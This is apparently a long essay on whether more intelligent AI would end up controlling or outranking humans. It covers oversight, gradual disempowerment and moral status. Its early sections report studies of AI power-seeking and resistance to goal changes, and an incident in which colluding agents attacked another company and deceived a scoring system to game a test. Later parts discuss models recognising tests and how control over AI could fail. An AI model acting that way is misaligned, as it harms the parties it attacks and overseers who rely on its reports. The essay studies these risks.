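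People look after cats but also control their lives. Much of what this argument counts as peaceful would therefore still be dominance. The argument gives some reason to doubt that AI systems would exterminate people, but much less reason to expect that people would stay in control.

### What AI systems have done so far

If intelligence brought a drive for power, we would expect more capable AI systems to seek power more often. *SysAdmin* (2026) tested leading models on system administration tasks, which routinely involve passwords and permissions. An AI judge detected power-seeking in 1.82 per cent of tasks. After correction for the judge's errors, which included 11 false alarms, 40 cases remained. In a separate experiment, the researchers told models to pursue instrumental goals and found that power-seeking was easy to detect, so the judge probably wasn't missing most of it.

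A rate of 1.82 per cent could still matter, since an agent that did 1,000 such tasks a day would seek power about 18 times. The researchers also observed models resisting changes to their goals, a standard example of instrumental convergence.

The overall average doesn't show whether more capable models seek power more often. Even a clear rise with capability would be hard to interpret. Carlsmith notes that an agent can't seek power until it recognises a way to get it, so a stronger model might seek power more often because it recognises more opportunities. The calculation also implies a low rate on routine tasks in which a model has little to gain from extra power, so a low rate on those tasks is weaker evidence about a system with a realistic chance of taking control.

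The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of what agents do when breaking the rules looks more useful than following them. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI had earlier said that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, the technology news site The Decoder reported, but METR's investigation in August found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, also describes long, coordinated efforts to deceive the scoring system (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

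As Zador and LeCun would expect, the agents don't seem to have had any drive to dominate. But they attacked another company's computers as a means to another goal, apparently just a test score, which is the kind of behaviour Russell warned about. The attack also counts against Thorstad's view that capable systems will weigh their goals against other people's interests, although at least one agent refused to join in because it considered the activity malicious. Attacking one company is also far from trying to disempower humanity.

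The finding about motive is tentative, partly because 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. METR had already urged AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind their most serious incidents and how training and working conditions produced them. Such investigations might show whether agents like these would give up a plan once it became risky, or whether they cared so much about the score that almost any chance of success seemed worth taking.

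## Whether the less intelligent can stay in charge

An AI system that sought power might still fail to get it if people could check its work and replace it when it misbehaved. People already check and replace experts who know far more than they do, such as accountants and engineers. Some of these relationships look like counterexamples to the claim that the more intelligent side ends up in control.

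### Bosses and their cleverer staff

LeCun often compares future AI systems to office staff. According to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation*, he expects everyone to manage "a staff of intelligent machines", much as leaders in politics and universities already manage people more intelligent than they are in specific areas.

A minister stays in charge of a cleverer adviser mainly because only the minister's signature has legal force. The minister can also dismiss the adviser and find a qualified replacement. But advisers can influence decisions by choosing what the minister reads, and staff have sometimes taken over completely. The Frankish kings kept their title but let their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, run the government and lead the army. The soldiers got used to following the mayors, and in 751 one mayor, Pippin, deposed the king and took the throne.

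Shareholders usually know much less about a company than its managers do. They stay in charge because the law lets them replace the board, and because they can judge the managers by the company's profits without understanding each decision. This works only if somebody honest and competent measures the profits. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in 2001 after its managers hid large debts and its auditors approved the accounts.

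A client often can't judge a lawyer's advice, and may learn little from the result, since a good lawyer can lose a weak case. But the client can ask another lawyer, who is about as able and would like the work. A professional body can also stop a dishonest lawyer from practising.

Rost uses central banks as an example. Few members of a legislature could set interest rates well, but they can compare inflation with the bank's target, question the bank's governor in public with help from their own economists, and appoint someone else when the governor's term ends. These checks work fairly independently, so a bank that explains its reasoning badly still has to answer questions, and its leaders can still lose their jobs.

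The less able side doesn't need to be able to do the expert's job in any of these cases, which is good evidence that a moderate lead in ability doesn't bring control by itself. However, each arrangement relies on someone who can recognise bad work, such as an auditor, a rival lawyer or an economist, and these checkers are all roughly as able as the expert. If a machine were far more capable than every possible checker, its owner might have no one to ask for a second opinion. LeCun is describing machines that don't yet exist, since he says in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that human-level AI is still quite a while away.

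### When honesty pays

Checking will keep an expert who cares only about personal gain honest if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is larger than the gain from cheating.

Suppose an accountant could gain 2 by cheating a client and would lose 10 if the client found out. If the client has a 50 per cent chance of finding out, the expected loss is 5, which is more than the gain, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to 1 and cheating is worthwhile.

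| Chance of detection | Expected loss with a penalty of 10 | Penalty needed to outweigh a gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | More than 4 |
| 20% | 2 | More than 10 |
| 10% | 1 | More than 20 |
| 1% | 0.1 | More than 200 |

A wider capability gap makes cheating harder to detect, because a much more capable expert can cheat in ways the client has never thought of. A more capable system may also recognise when someone is testing it. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests (ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026)). A test that the system recognises may add almost nothing to the chance of catching it.

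Heavier penalties can only partly make up for a low chance of detection, since an accountant who cheats cannot lose more than they have. Shutting down an AI system penalises it only if its motives give it a reason to avoid shutdown. The gain from cheating also rises as people entrust the system with more. If an accountant faces a 50 per cent chance of detection and a penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 5, so the accountant is honest when the gain is 2 but not when it is 6.

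Catching the expert isn't enough if the client can't impose the penalty. If the client catches half of all cheating but can punish only three in ten of the cases it catches, the expert's expected loss from cheating falls from 5 to 1.5, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. The last Frankish king before Pippin presumably knew that Pippin was running his kingdom, but he didn't have the power to stop him.

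People can raise the chance of detection by using more checkers. Three auditors who each have an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing cheating will together catch about 27 per cent of it. The accountant can then expect to lose 2.7, which is enough to deter cheating for a gain of 2. But if the auditors all learned the same methods and overlook the same tricks, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many the client hires.

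The condition is pessimistic because it leaves out experts who wouldn't cheat even if they could get away with it. Most people trust their doctors partly because they believe their doctors wouldn't cheat them. If a machine became too capable for people to check, they would have to rely on it caring about them.

### The baby and its mother

Hinton told reporters at a Las Vegas conference in August 2026 that he doubts people can keep control of more intelligent machines "in the simple way of just outthinking them" (Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*). At the same conference a year earlier, he had said that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He recommends giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they protect people instead of trying to overpower them (Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of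 AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

Lawyers work for clients and managers work for shareholders, so a mother and her baby aren't the only model of a more capable party serving a less capable one. The mother and baby relationship is unusual because the gap in ability is so wide. A baby can't replace its mother, go to court, or detect and punish bad care, yet most mothers look after their babies because they love them.

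Hinton gave a newer version of the argument at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026. He said a baby's crying can determine what its mother does because instinct drives her to respond. ABC Color reports that he also considered what would happen if a superintelligence could rewrite its own code. A mother might wish she could sleep through the crying, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because she knows her baby would suffer. Hinton wants AI systems to feel the same way about their concern for people.

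This part of the argument is sound if the system really cares about people. An agent that wants people to do well has a reason to keep wanting it, since it can expect them to do worse if it stops. The same tendency to preserve goals that would make a system with the wrong goals hard to correct would help a caring system stay caring.

Over millions of years, natural selection shaped mothers to care for their babies, because mothers who ignored their babies left fewer descendants. AI developers have no comparable process for making an AI care for humans, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that researchers have no reliable method of making a superintelligence put human safety first. Even human mothers sometimes fail to protect their babies, but relatives, doctors and courts can step in.

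Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions the science behind maternal instinct and notes that Hinton has also mentioned social pressure on mothers. If that pressure helps protect the baby, the baby is safe partly because other adults can judge its mother, which makes the case more like the client and the lawyer. Hinton expects something similar among machines. At a 2026 conference in Toronto, he said only caring AI systems would protect people from rogue ones (BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*).

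A baby also probably doesn't control its mother in the sense that matters here. It can get her out of bed at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and who looks after it, and it can't overrule or replace her. Hinton seems to accept this, since he contrasts an assistant, "someone you can fire", with a mother, whom you can't (TechCentral.ie). So although his example is good evidence that a more intelligent agent need not harm a less intelligent one, it is poor evidence that the less intelligent one can stay in charge. Babies also grow up and take over their own lives, whereas people looked after by a superintelligence might remain dependent on it permanently.

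### Six tests of a superintelligent authority

Rost argues that theories of government take for granted that rulers and citizens have roughly comparable minds. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, thought political power was legitimate only if its holders could justify it with reasons that citizens could follow. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, thought people could accept even an authority whose reasoning they didn't understand, provided that obeying it helped them do what they already had reason to do and that they could judge its record.

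To see what happens when minds aren't comparable, Rost imagines a superintelligence with one limited public job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve the system, they must renew its mandate regularly, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost then applies six tests, all of which an authority must pass, and illustrates each with an existing institution.

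| Test | Question | Existing example | Rost's verdict on the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and accept its reasons? | A secret algorithm that advises judges | Fails, and a solution needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, make it answer and punish it? | Central banks | Fails, though technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved, though technical progress might help |
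| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Fails, and a solution needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, though better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, though better institutions might help |

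The Roman dictatorship shows how people used to shut down a powerful agent. In an emergency, the Senate could give one man full authority for up to six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes such successes to the dictator's limited advantage over everyone else and to the consequences he would face if he stayed. Without those limits, Romans had to rely on the dictator's goodwill. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and senators killed him to remove him from power.

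Rost's main finding is that the checks on a superintelligence all weaken at once if its overseers can't understand what it is doing. They need that understanding to follow its reasons, evaluate its work and contest its decisions. A central bank, by contrast, can be secretive and still accountable, because legislators have other ways to judge it.

The system's limited job might also grow. If it did well, legislatures could sensibly give it more to do, and in an emergency people might let it exceed its mandate and approve this afterwards. It could also argue that its job overlapped with others, since trade, energy and defence all affect one another. People could authorise every step and still end up with very little left to decide for themselves.

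Someone could object that Rost's tests come from theories about humans governing humans, so a superhuman system was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get varied results, so the tests don't condemn everything. This answers the charge that the tests are too strict. But Rost counts a capability gap as radical once overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail almost by definition when the gap is radical. The analysis helps predict what would break and in what order people might repair it, but it doesn't establish how large a lead would cause the damage. For example, people might still be able to hold an AI system somewhat better than every economist accountable for inflation, because anyone can see what happens to prices.

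Oversight can also fail when the gap in intelligence is small or absent. Rost's example for legitimacy is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it in sentencing as long as they received warnings about its limits. The court couldn't check the program properly because its developer kept its workings a trade secret, not because of the program's intelligence. Later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers.

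### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further than Rost. He writes that there is "no meaningful way" for people to control a superhuman AI that improves itself, which he calls inherently uncontrollable because people could neither understand nor predict it. If he is right, even a well-designed government, court or company could not control one.

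People can sometimes control things they can't predict. Nobody can predict Stockfish's next move, but its owner can close the program. Banks can't predict how their customers will spend their money, but they can limit how much each customer withdraws. People often control others by restricting their options, which doesn't require predicting their choices. Aguirre's claim therefore depends on a superintelligence being able to escape any restriction that people could impose. That is plausible if it has access to money, networks and people it can persuade, but less plausible if it runs on one isolated computer that does very little.

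Aguirre thinks people can stay in charge by acting before superintelligence exists. As Bostrom pointed out, humans have the advantage of moving first, which gorillas didn't have. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. He would still allow powerful tools, as long as they didn't combine a high degree of independence, broad ability and superhuman intelligence. His plan depends on governments agreeing to the caps and enforcing them, rather than on anyone outthinking a superintelligence.

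The opposing view is that people won't face a superintelligence alone. Many AI systems might exist, with different makers and different jobs, and they could check one another while courts, armies and regulators continued their work. Like the client with two lawyers, people wouldn't need to match any of the systems, because each could expose another's cheating and might have a reason to. Rost thinks having several systems with different objectives might reduce both the danger of a single point of failure and the problem of domination.

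AI systems can keep one another in check only if they are close enough in ability to catch one another and different enough not to share weaknesses. The arrangement also fails if they join forces, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. But those agents all came from one company, and systems that competing companies trained for different purposes might be less inclined to cooperate.

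People would also need to know which system to believe. If two systems accused each other of cheating and nobody could follow the evidence, people would end up believing the more persuasive one. Hinton argues that defenders in general, even if they have more resources than an attacker, have to succeed every time because the attacker needs only one success (Egan). Institutions can reduce this danger by ensuring that one success isn't enough, for example by requiring approval from several people in different places before anyone can move a large sum of money or launch a weapon.

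### Losing control when nobody takes it

All these arrangements guard against an agent that cheats or rebels. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because firms need workers and customers, ideologies need believers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines could fill these roles better or more cheaply, organisations would have less reason to care what people wanted.

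People might lose influence over their government if it no longer depends on them for revenue. If a government raises 80 per cent of its revenue from people's work and spending, a strike that stops a quarter of those payments costs it 20 per cent of its revenue, so it has good reason to listen. If AI companies later provide 90 per cent of the revenue and people only 10, the same strike costs it 2.5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which need little from their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

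Governments also need people to enforce their decisions. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces didn't fire on them. Soldiers and police officers have families in the crowd and can refuse an order. If machines did their work and always obeyed, a government could suppress a protest that human forces would have allowed. AI could also help the government predict unrest and stop people from organising.

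The legal system could change in a similar way. Officials and judges now use their own judgement when they apply the law, and citizens can argue with them. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, the laws might become so complicated that nobody could challenge a decision without help from another AI.

This could happen without any government planning it. A government might automate its army because a rival state is doing so, and its offices because machines cost less and reduce bribery. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems for guidance on which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people would struggle to keep even basic freedoms under a government that no longer needed its citizens.

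This route to disempowerment requires neither a superintelligence nor premise (4). The machines only have to be good enough and cheap enough for organisations to prefer them to people. It also isn't clear who would end up dominant. A few owners or officials might command the machines and rule everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think even those few might lose control, because machines would do so much work so quickly that nobody could supervise it closely.

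One objection is that governments, markets and culture can correct one another. If people lost their jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would then depend on a government that didn't depend on them. But such dependence need not leave people powerless. Many pensioners live mainly on state payments, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has also remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues. However, it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if all those needs disappeared together.

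Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. They describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against changes they disliked. What people believe about AI can matter as much as what it does, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail by leading customers to withdraw their money. Fear of losing control could lead people to demand limits long before they lost it. But he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could also cause major conflict.

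Jedlička is right that a trend can reverse when people notice where it is heading. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they expect competition to defeat much of it. A firm that keeps its human staff may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps its human army may fear its neighbours. Jedlička's historical examples show that people can influence how a technology develops, but they don't show that people will manage to do so with AI.

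Much therefore depends on when people object. They have the most influence while governments and firms still need them, but they may have little reason to object then. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. By the time most people saw their pay fall, a strike might already be much less effective.

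## Whether lesser intelligence makes humans inferior

Turing expected people to feel humbled by machines that think better than they do, even if people stayed in control. Whether people would also be inferior to such machines depends on what "inferior" means. The word has at least four senses:

- Less able. Someone is worse at a task, or at thinking in general.
- Lower in moral status. Someone's interests and claims count for less for their own sake.
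- Having a weaker claim to rule. Someone else has a better right to make decisions for everyone.
- Lower in social standing. Someone ranks beneath another person, as a servant once ranked beneath a lord.

Being less capable doesn't make an agent inferior in any other sense. A surgeon is far better at surgery than her patient, but his pain matters as much as hers, she can't operate without his consent, and he owes her no deference in everyday life. Inferring lower moral worth, authority or social status from lower ability requires an extra premise, such as that the wiser should rule.

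### Rule by the wiser

Plato defended that premise in the *Republic* by comparing a city to a ship. The sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation, and they call the one person who has studied the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato concluded that philosophers should rule, after training until the age of fifty. But a navigator who knows the way to Egypt has no right to take passengers there if they want to go to Sicily. Plato would answer that philosophers also know which destination is best.

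Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that people who can plan ahead naturally rule those who can only carry out plans with their bodies, and he used this to defend slavery. He also saw merit in rule by the many, since ordinary people can pool what they know, and a diner judges a meal better than the cook does. But if some people surpassed the rest as clearly as gods were supposed to surpass humans, and their subjects could see it, he thought it would be better for the superior group to rule permanently. He didn't think such people existed, but a superintelligence might come close to that level of superiority.

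The best-known reply comes from a letter that Thomas Jefferson wrote as US president in February 1809 to Henri Grégoire, a French bishop who opposed slavery. Jefferson had published doubts about the intellectual ability of Black people, but he told Grégoire that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights" (Jefferson, in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*). He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding didn't make him lord of other people's persons or property.

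Jefferson violated this principle by enslaving hundreds of people. In October 1809 he was still rejecting Grégoire's claim that race has no bearing on intelligence (Jefferson, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow*). But the argument about Newton doesn't depend on Jefferson's character or his false beliefs about race. It holds even when one side really is more intelligent, so it applies to machines too.

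The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone has the right to rule because they know best. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if people could generally accept the claim to expertise, leaving aside objections that are simply crazy. Reasonable people can doubt that economists or graduates know best, so he thinks neither group may rule on that basis.

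Even so, Estlund takes Plato's argument seriously. He writes elsewhere that if some people know what society should do, there is a strong reason to give them the power to make sure society does it, although other moral considerations might outweigh this reason. One could be a right not to live under laws that others impose without giving you an equal say. Estlund compares this to the right against paternalism, which protects people from interference meant for their own good.

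### The reply from competence

Caplan thinks "because I know best", if true, is a much better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us" (Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006)). He argues that majorities boss people around too, and that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff mainly stops the majority from bossing consumers (Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006)). Estlund agrees that majorities give orders and that some bosses are legitimate, but he denies that knowing best makes them legitimate (Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006)).

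Jason Brennan, a political philosopher, gives a better reply in his book *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions about their lives, liberty and property. If a jury ignored the evidence and convicted a defendant by tossing a coin, nobody would think he had to accept the verdict. Brennan thinks ill-informed voters treat their fellow citizens similarly, which could justify giving those voters less power. His argument avoids Estlund's fallacy because it doesn't depend on expertise giving anyone a right to rule.

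Whether a very large capability gap would strengthen Brennan's argument depends on whether the standard for competence stays fixed or rises when something better becomes available. Suppose a jury must reach the right verdict in at least 80 per cent of cases to be competent, and juries manage 85 per cent. If someone builds a machine that manages 99 per cent, juries still meet that standard. But the standard could rise, as it has in surgery. A surgeon who never washed his hands was competent by the standards of 1800 and would be dangerously negligent now. If the machine could prevent 14 wrong verdicts in every 100 trials, it would be hard to justify ignoring it.

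A court can use the machine without letting it decide cases, however, just as courts rely on laboratories to analyse DNA. If people kept the final decision, they would sometimes reject good advice, and defendants would suffer for it. This drawback grows as the machine improves.

Medicine offers an encouraging example, because patients' legal right to refuse treatment has become stronger since 1900 even though doctors' knowledge has pulled much further ahead of theirs. Parents have authority over small children, but it ends when the children grow up, even if the parents remain far more intelligent. That authority depends on what the child can understand and decide, not on how much more intelligent the parents are, so building a superintelligence would not put adults in the position of children.

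People would also have to recognise who the expert was. *Authority and Expertise* points out that an expert's instructions are little help to someone who finds them as hard to interpret as the matter is to judge alone. Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that robust enough expertise is often unavailable for complex political decisions. A superintelligence could overcome some of these doubts with an outstanding record of predicting epidemics or preventing recessions. But that record wouldn't show that it knew how much freedom to give up for safety, since people disagree about what the right answer would be. A larger gap in intelligence therefore strengthens the case for rule by the wiser mainly where people already agree on the aim.

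### Thresholds and degrees

Whether more intelligent beings matter more is a separate question from whether they should rule. According to the threshold view of moral status, all persons count equally, however much they differ in ability. John Rawls compared this kind of equality to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even if some are nearer the centre. The philosopher Allen Buchanan places the threshold at the capacity to be accountable for reasons, which means being able to understand why one should or shouldn't do something and to answer for one's choice.

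Shelly Kagan defends the view that moral status comes in degrees. As Shulman and Bostrom summarise his view in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), how much an interest counts depends partly on the status of the being that has it, and status depends on psychological abilities and potential. Suppose a person has a status of 1, a dog 0.3 and a superior being 3. If all three suffer a pain of size 10, the dog's pain counts as 3, the person's as 10 and the superior being's as 30. The superior being's pain would outweigh the person's even if it were only half as bad as the person's.

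Philosophers have debated such beings mainly in connection with enhanced humans. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that giving a mouse the mind of a person would raise its moral status. Jeff McMahan and Thomas Douglas take seriously the possibility that further improvement could raise a being's status above that of persons. Buchanan is doubtful. He thinks enhanced humans might be kinder, wiser and more admirable than anyone alive today, but some people are already more admirable than others, and we don't conclude that they have higher moral status.

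Defenders of the threshold have to explain why losing enough of an ability can lower a being's status while gaining more never raises it. Voting works like this, since a 17-year-old has no vote and an 80-year-old has no more votes than an 18-year-old. But there can also be a second, higher threshold, as in the United States, where a citizen can vote at 18 but must be 35 to become president.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks there is probably a threshold of moral status above personhood, although he can't say where it is. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, he argues that beings below a given status can't adequately describe what it takes to reach it. A mouse has no idea what accountability is, so our failure to describe a higher status is no evidence against one. He infers a higher status from the fact that people sacrifice rocks before animals and animals before persons,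 which is a short series to extrapolate from. Our failure to describe a higher status isn't evidence for one either, because we would be equally unable to describe it if it didn't exist.

Most people think it would be wrong to kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five others, but surgeons routinely use heart valves from pigs. If some beings stood as far above persons as persons supposedly stand above pigs, they might be permitted to use people in the same way. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating such beings.

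In *Genetic enhancement, post-persons and moral status*, David DeGrazia argues that anyone who ranks persons above other sentient beings in moral status should accept that some beings could rank above persons. He tentatively prefers to drop the idea of levels. All sentient beings would then have moral status, and how we should treat them would differ only where their interests differ. A person has an interest in choosing a career and a pig doesn't, but that is no reason to care less about the pig's pain.

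### Why sentience counts

Whether a being matters morally is usually thought to depend on whether it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. A being that feels nothing seems to have nothing to gain or lose. The chess program Stockfish plays better than any human, but if it feels nothing, deleting it does it no harm. A newborn baby can't play chess or follow an argument, yet hurting it is wrong because it feels pain. In 1789, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that the moral question about animals is whether they can suffer, rather than whether they can reason or talk.

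Intelligence can still affect what a being has at stake. Someone who has spent ten years writing a book loses something by dying that a mouse can't lose. But greater intelligence doesn't always make an interest stronger. A dog at the vet may be more frightened than a person at the dentist because, unlike the person, it doesn't know that the pain will soon stop.

Not everyone accepts that moral status requires sentience. Shulman and Bostrom note that Kagan discusses moral status for AI systems that pursue goals without being conscious. If such systems had moral status, it would be because they had goals of their own, and an agent can have those without being particularly intelligent.

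### Digital minds with stronger claims

Shulman and Bostrom describe another way machines' claims could outweigh ours, even if everyone's interests count equally. They assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious, and distinguish a super-patient, which would have a higher moral status than humans, from a super-beneficiary, which would turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. They focus mostly on super-beneficiaries, which are less controversial because they don't require a status above persons.

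A digital mind might be a super-beneficiary because it needs little energy to run. In one example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people, fitting thousands of years of experience into one year.

Artificial minds might also enjoy life more than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because an animal can lose its whole future in a brief fire, but can't gain nearly as much from any single meal. Designers could make minds whose pleasures are as strong as the worst human pains. If well-being means getting what you want, they could also make minds that are very easy to please, such as one that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist. Many people will doubt that such a mind has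 a very good life, and some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences from well-being for this reason.

Most of the traits that could make a mind a super-beneficiary don't require high intelligence. A fairly simple mind could be cheap to run, fast and blissfully happy. A super-beneficiary's stronger claim to resources also wouldn't make people inferior to it. A diabetic has a stronger claim to a dose of insulin than a healthy professor because the diabetic needs it more, but nobody thinks this means the professor matters less.

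However, humans could lose a great deal even if they counted equally with digital minds. Suppose a government pays a basic income of $10,000 a year to each of eight billion humans, and 792 billion digital minds then become entitled to equal shares of the same money. Each recipient would get $100, which might be plenty for a digital mind but wouldn't keep a human alive. If the digital minds could vote, they would also have 99 per cent of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans should hand over all their resources and die out if they are no longer useful.

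*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the original paper conflates one mind whose claim outweighs a person's with many minds whose claims do so only in total. The distinction matters for inferiority because losing a vote by 99 to 1 doesn't make someone inferior to any of the 99. But people whose basic income had fallen to $100 would still be badly off, even if no single mind's claim outweighed theirs.

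Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. If digital minds made the economy 100,000 times as large, the human share would still be ten times today's economy. It would be difficult to ensure that such a huge majority kept to the agreement. Designers might create digital minds that want to uphold it, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would be any better than genetically engineering children to approve of their parents' privileges.

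### Being set beneath someone

Someone can have full moral status and still be treated as an inferior. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, argues that people have a claim not to be set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Kolodny's *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* describes this as an ongoing relationship that can involve three kinds of inequality. One person may have more power over the other than the other has over them, be better able to give commands that people obey, or receive more respect, courtesy and willingness to help.

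One person can rank above another without being more intelligent. Rich Romans bought educated Greek slaves to teach their children, and the slaves ranked beneath pupils who knew far less. Even a difference in power isn't necessary. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) imagines a law that punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on Black people, although both punishments deter equally well. The law would still mark Black people as inferior. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that domination, in his sense, is a different complaint because it concerns interference with a person's choices.

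Many unequal relationships don't make anyone inferior in the objectionable sense. In *The Pecking Order*, a review of Kolodny's book of the same name, Wilson (2024) lists some conditions that make inequality less objectionable. The inequality may be brief, easy to escape or limited to a few matters. The people involved may also be equals in another relationship, as when a manager and her assistant each have one vote. Officials should have no more discretion than their job requires, and the people subject to them should have an equal opportunity to influence them.

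Kolodny thinks a person can be socially inferior only to another natural person. He calls it a category mistake to ask whether you rank above or below Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter & Gamble. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) applies this to machines. A traffic camera that issues fines has no will and can't look down on anyone. People also don't have to please it, as they may feel they have to please a police officer who has discretion over whom to search. Replacing officials with automated systems could therefore make society more equal.

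They exclude very advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, and such a system does seem different. Indonesia has no single point of view from which it could look down on you, but a conscious machine might. If someone copied a human mind into a computer and you had to obey the copy's orders every day, it would be odd to say that the copy couldn't be your superior merely because it ran on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the principle that minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. If we accept this, it is hard to see why a mind's material or origin should decide whether it can be socially superior.

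A machine without a will could still make some people inferior to others. Kolodny accepts that a slave owned by a whole family is inferior to each member of the family. If a company's AI decided who got jobs and loans, the people affected might be inferior to the executives who controlled it, though not to the AI itself.

Sparks and Jayaram also try to explain why many people would dislike being sentenced by a machine even if the sentence were fair. A judge evaluates the defendant, but the defendant can also blame the judge, and the judge can feel that blame. In a caste system, the higher castes judge the lower ones but treat criticism from them as inappropriate. We can complain about an automated system but can't sensibly resent it. People could at least hold a superintelligence responsible if it had a will. Whether they remained its equals would depend partly on whether it took their blame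 seriously, and intelligence alone wouldn't make it do so.

### Consistency about animals

Many people think pigs count for less than humans because pigs are less intelligent. If that is a good reason, humans should count for less than a superintelligence. Risse, a political philosopher, thinks human rights rest on an unspoken assumption that humans are superior to other forms of life. The arrival of intellectually superior machines would call this assumption into question. A machine might ignore people's conclusions, but people who wanted to object to how it treated them would need a principle that didn't also justify that treatment.

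The threshold view is one way to deny that lesser intelligence makes humans inferior. Pigs fall below the threshold because they can't be accountable for reasons, while humans and superintelligences are both above it. But some humans are below it too, including babies and people with very severe brain injuries. Defenders can say that babies will become accountable, but this doesn't apply to people whose injuries are permanent. Defenders also need to explain why there is no second threshold above humans, because it is suspicious if the only important one is just below the people drawing it.

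Another approach bases equality on relationships. Dienstag, in *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality*, argues that no single characteristic is shared by all humans and only humans, and that equality is a political achievement people maintain by taking part in friendship, family life and shared decisions. This can include people with brain injuries, who have families and fellow citizens, but it also makes equality depend on who takes part. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people may have closer ties to an AI assistant than to distant strangers. An argument that people may favour their own group would presumably also allow machines to favour theirs, and racists have long used similar arguments to defend their privileges.

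People could also accept the ranking and admit that a superintelligence would count for more than they do. This is consistent, and less disastrous than it sounds, because beings that count for less still count. If a pig's pain counts for a third as much as a person's, it is still wrong to cause the pig great pain to make sausage slightly cheaper. But people would have to accept that a superior being's interests could sometimes justify seriously harming them, and few would accept this if they were the ones being harmed.

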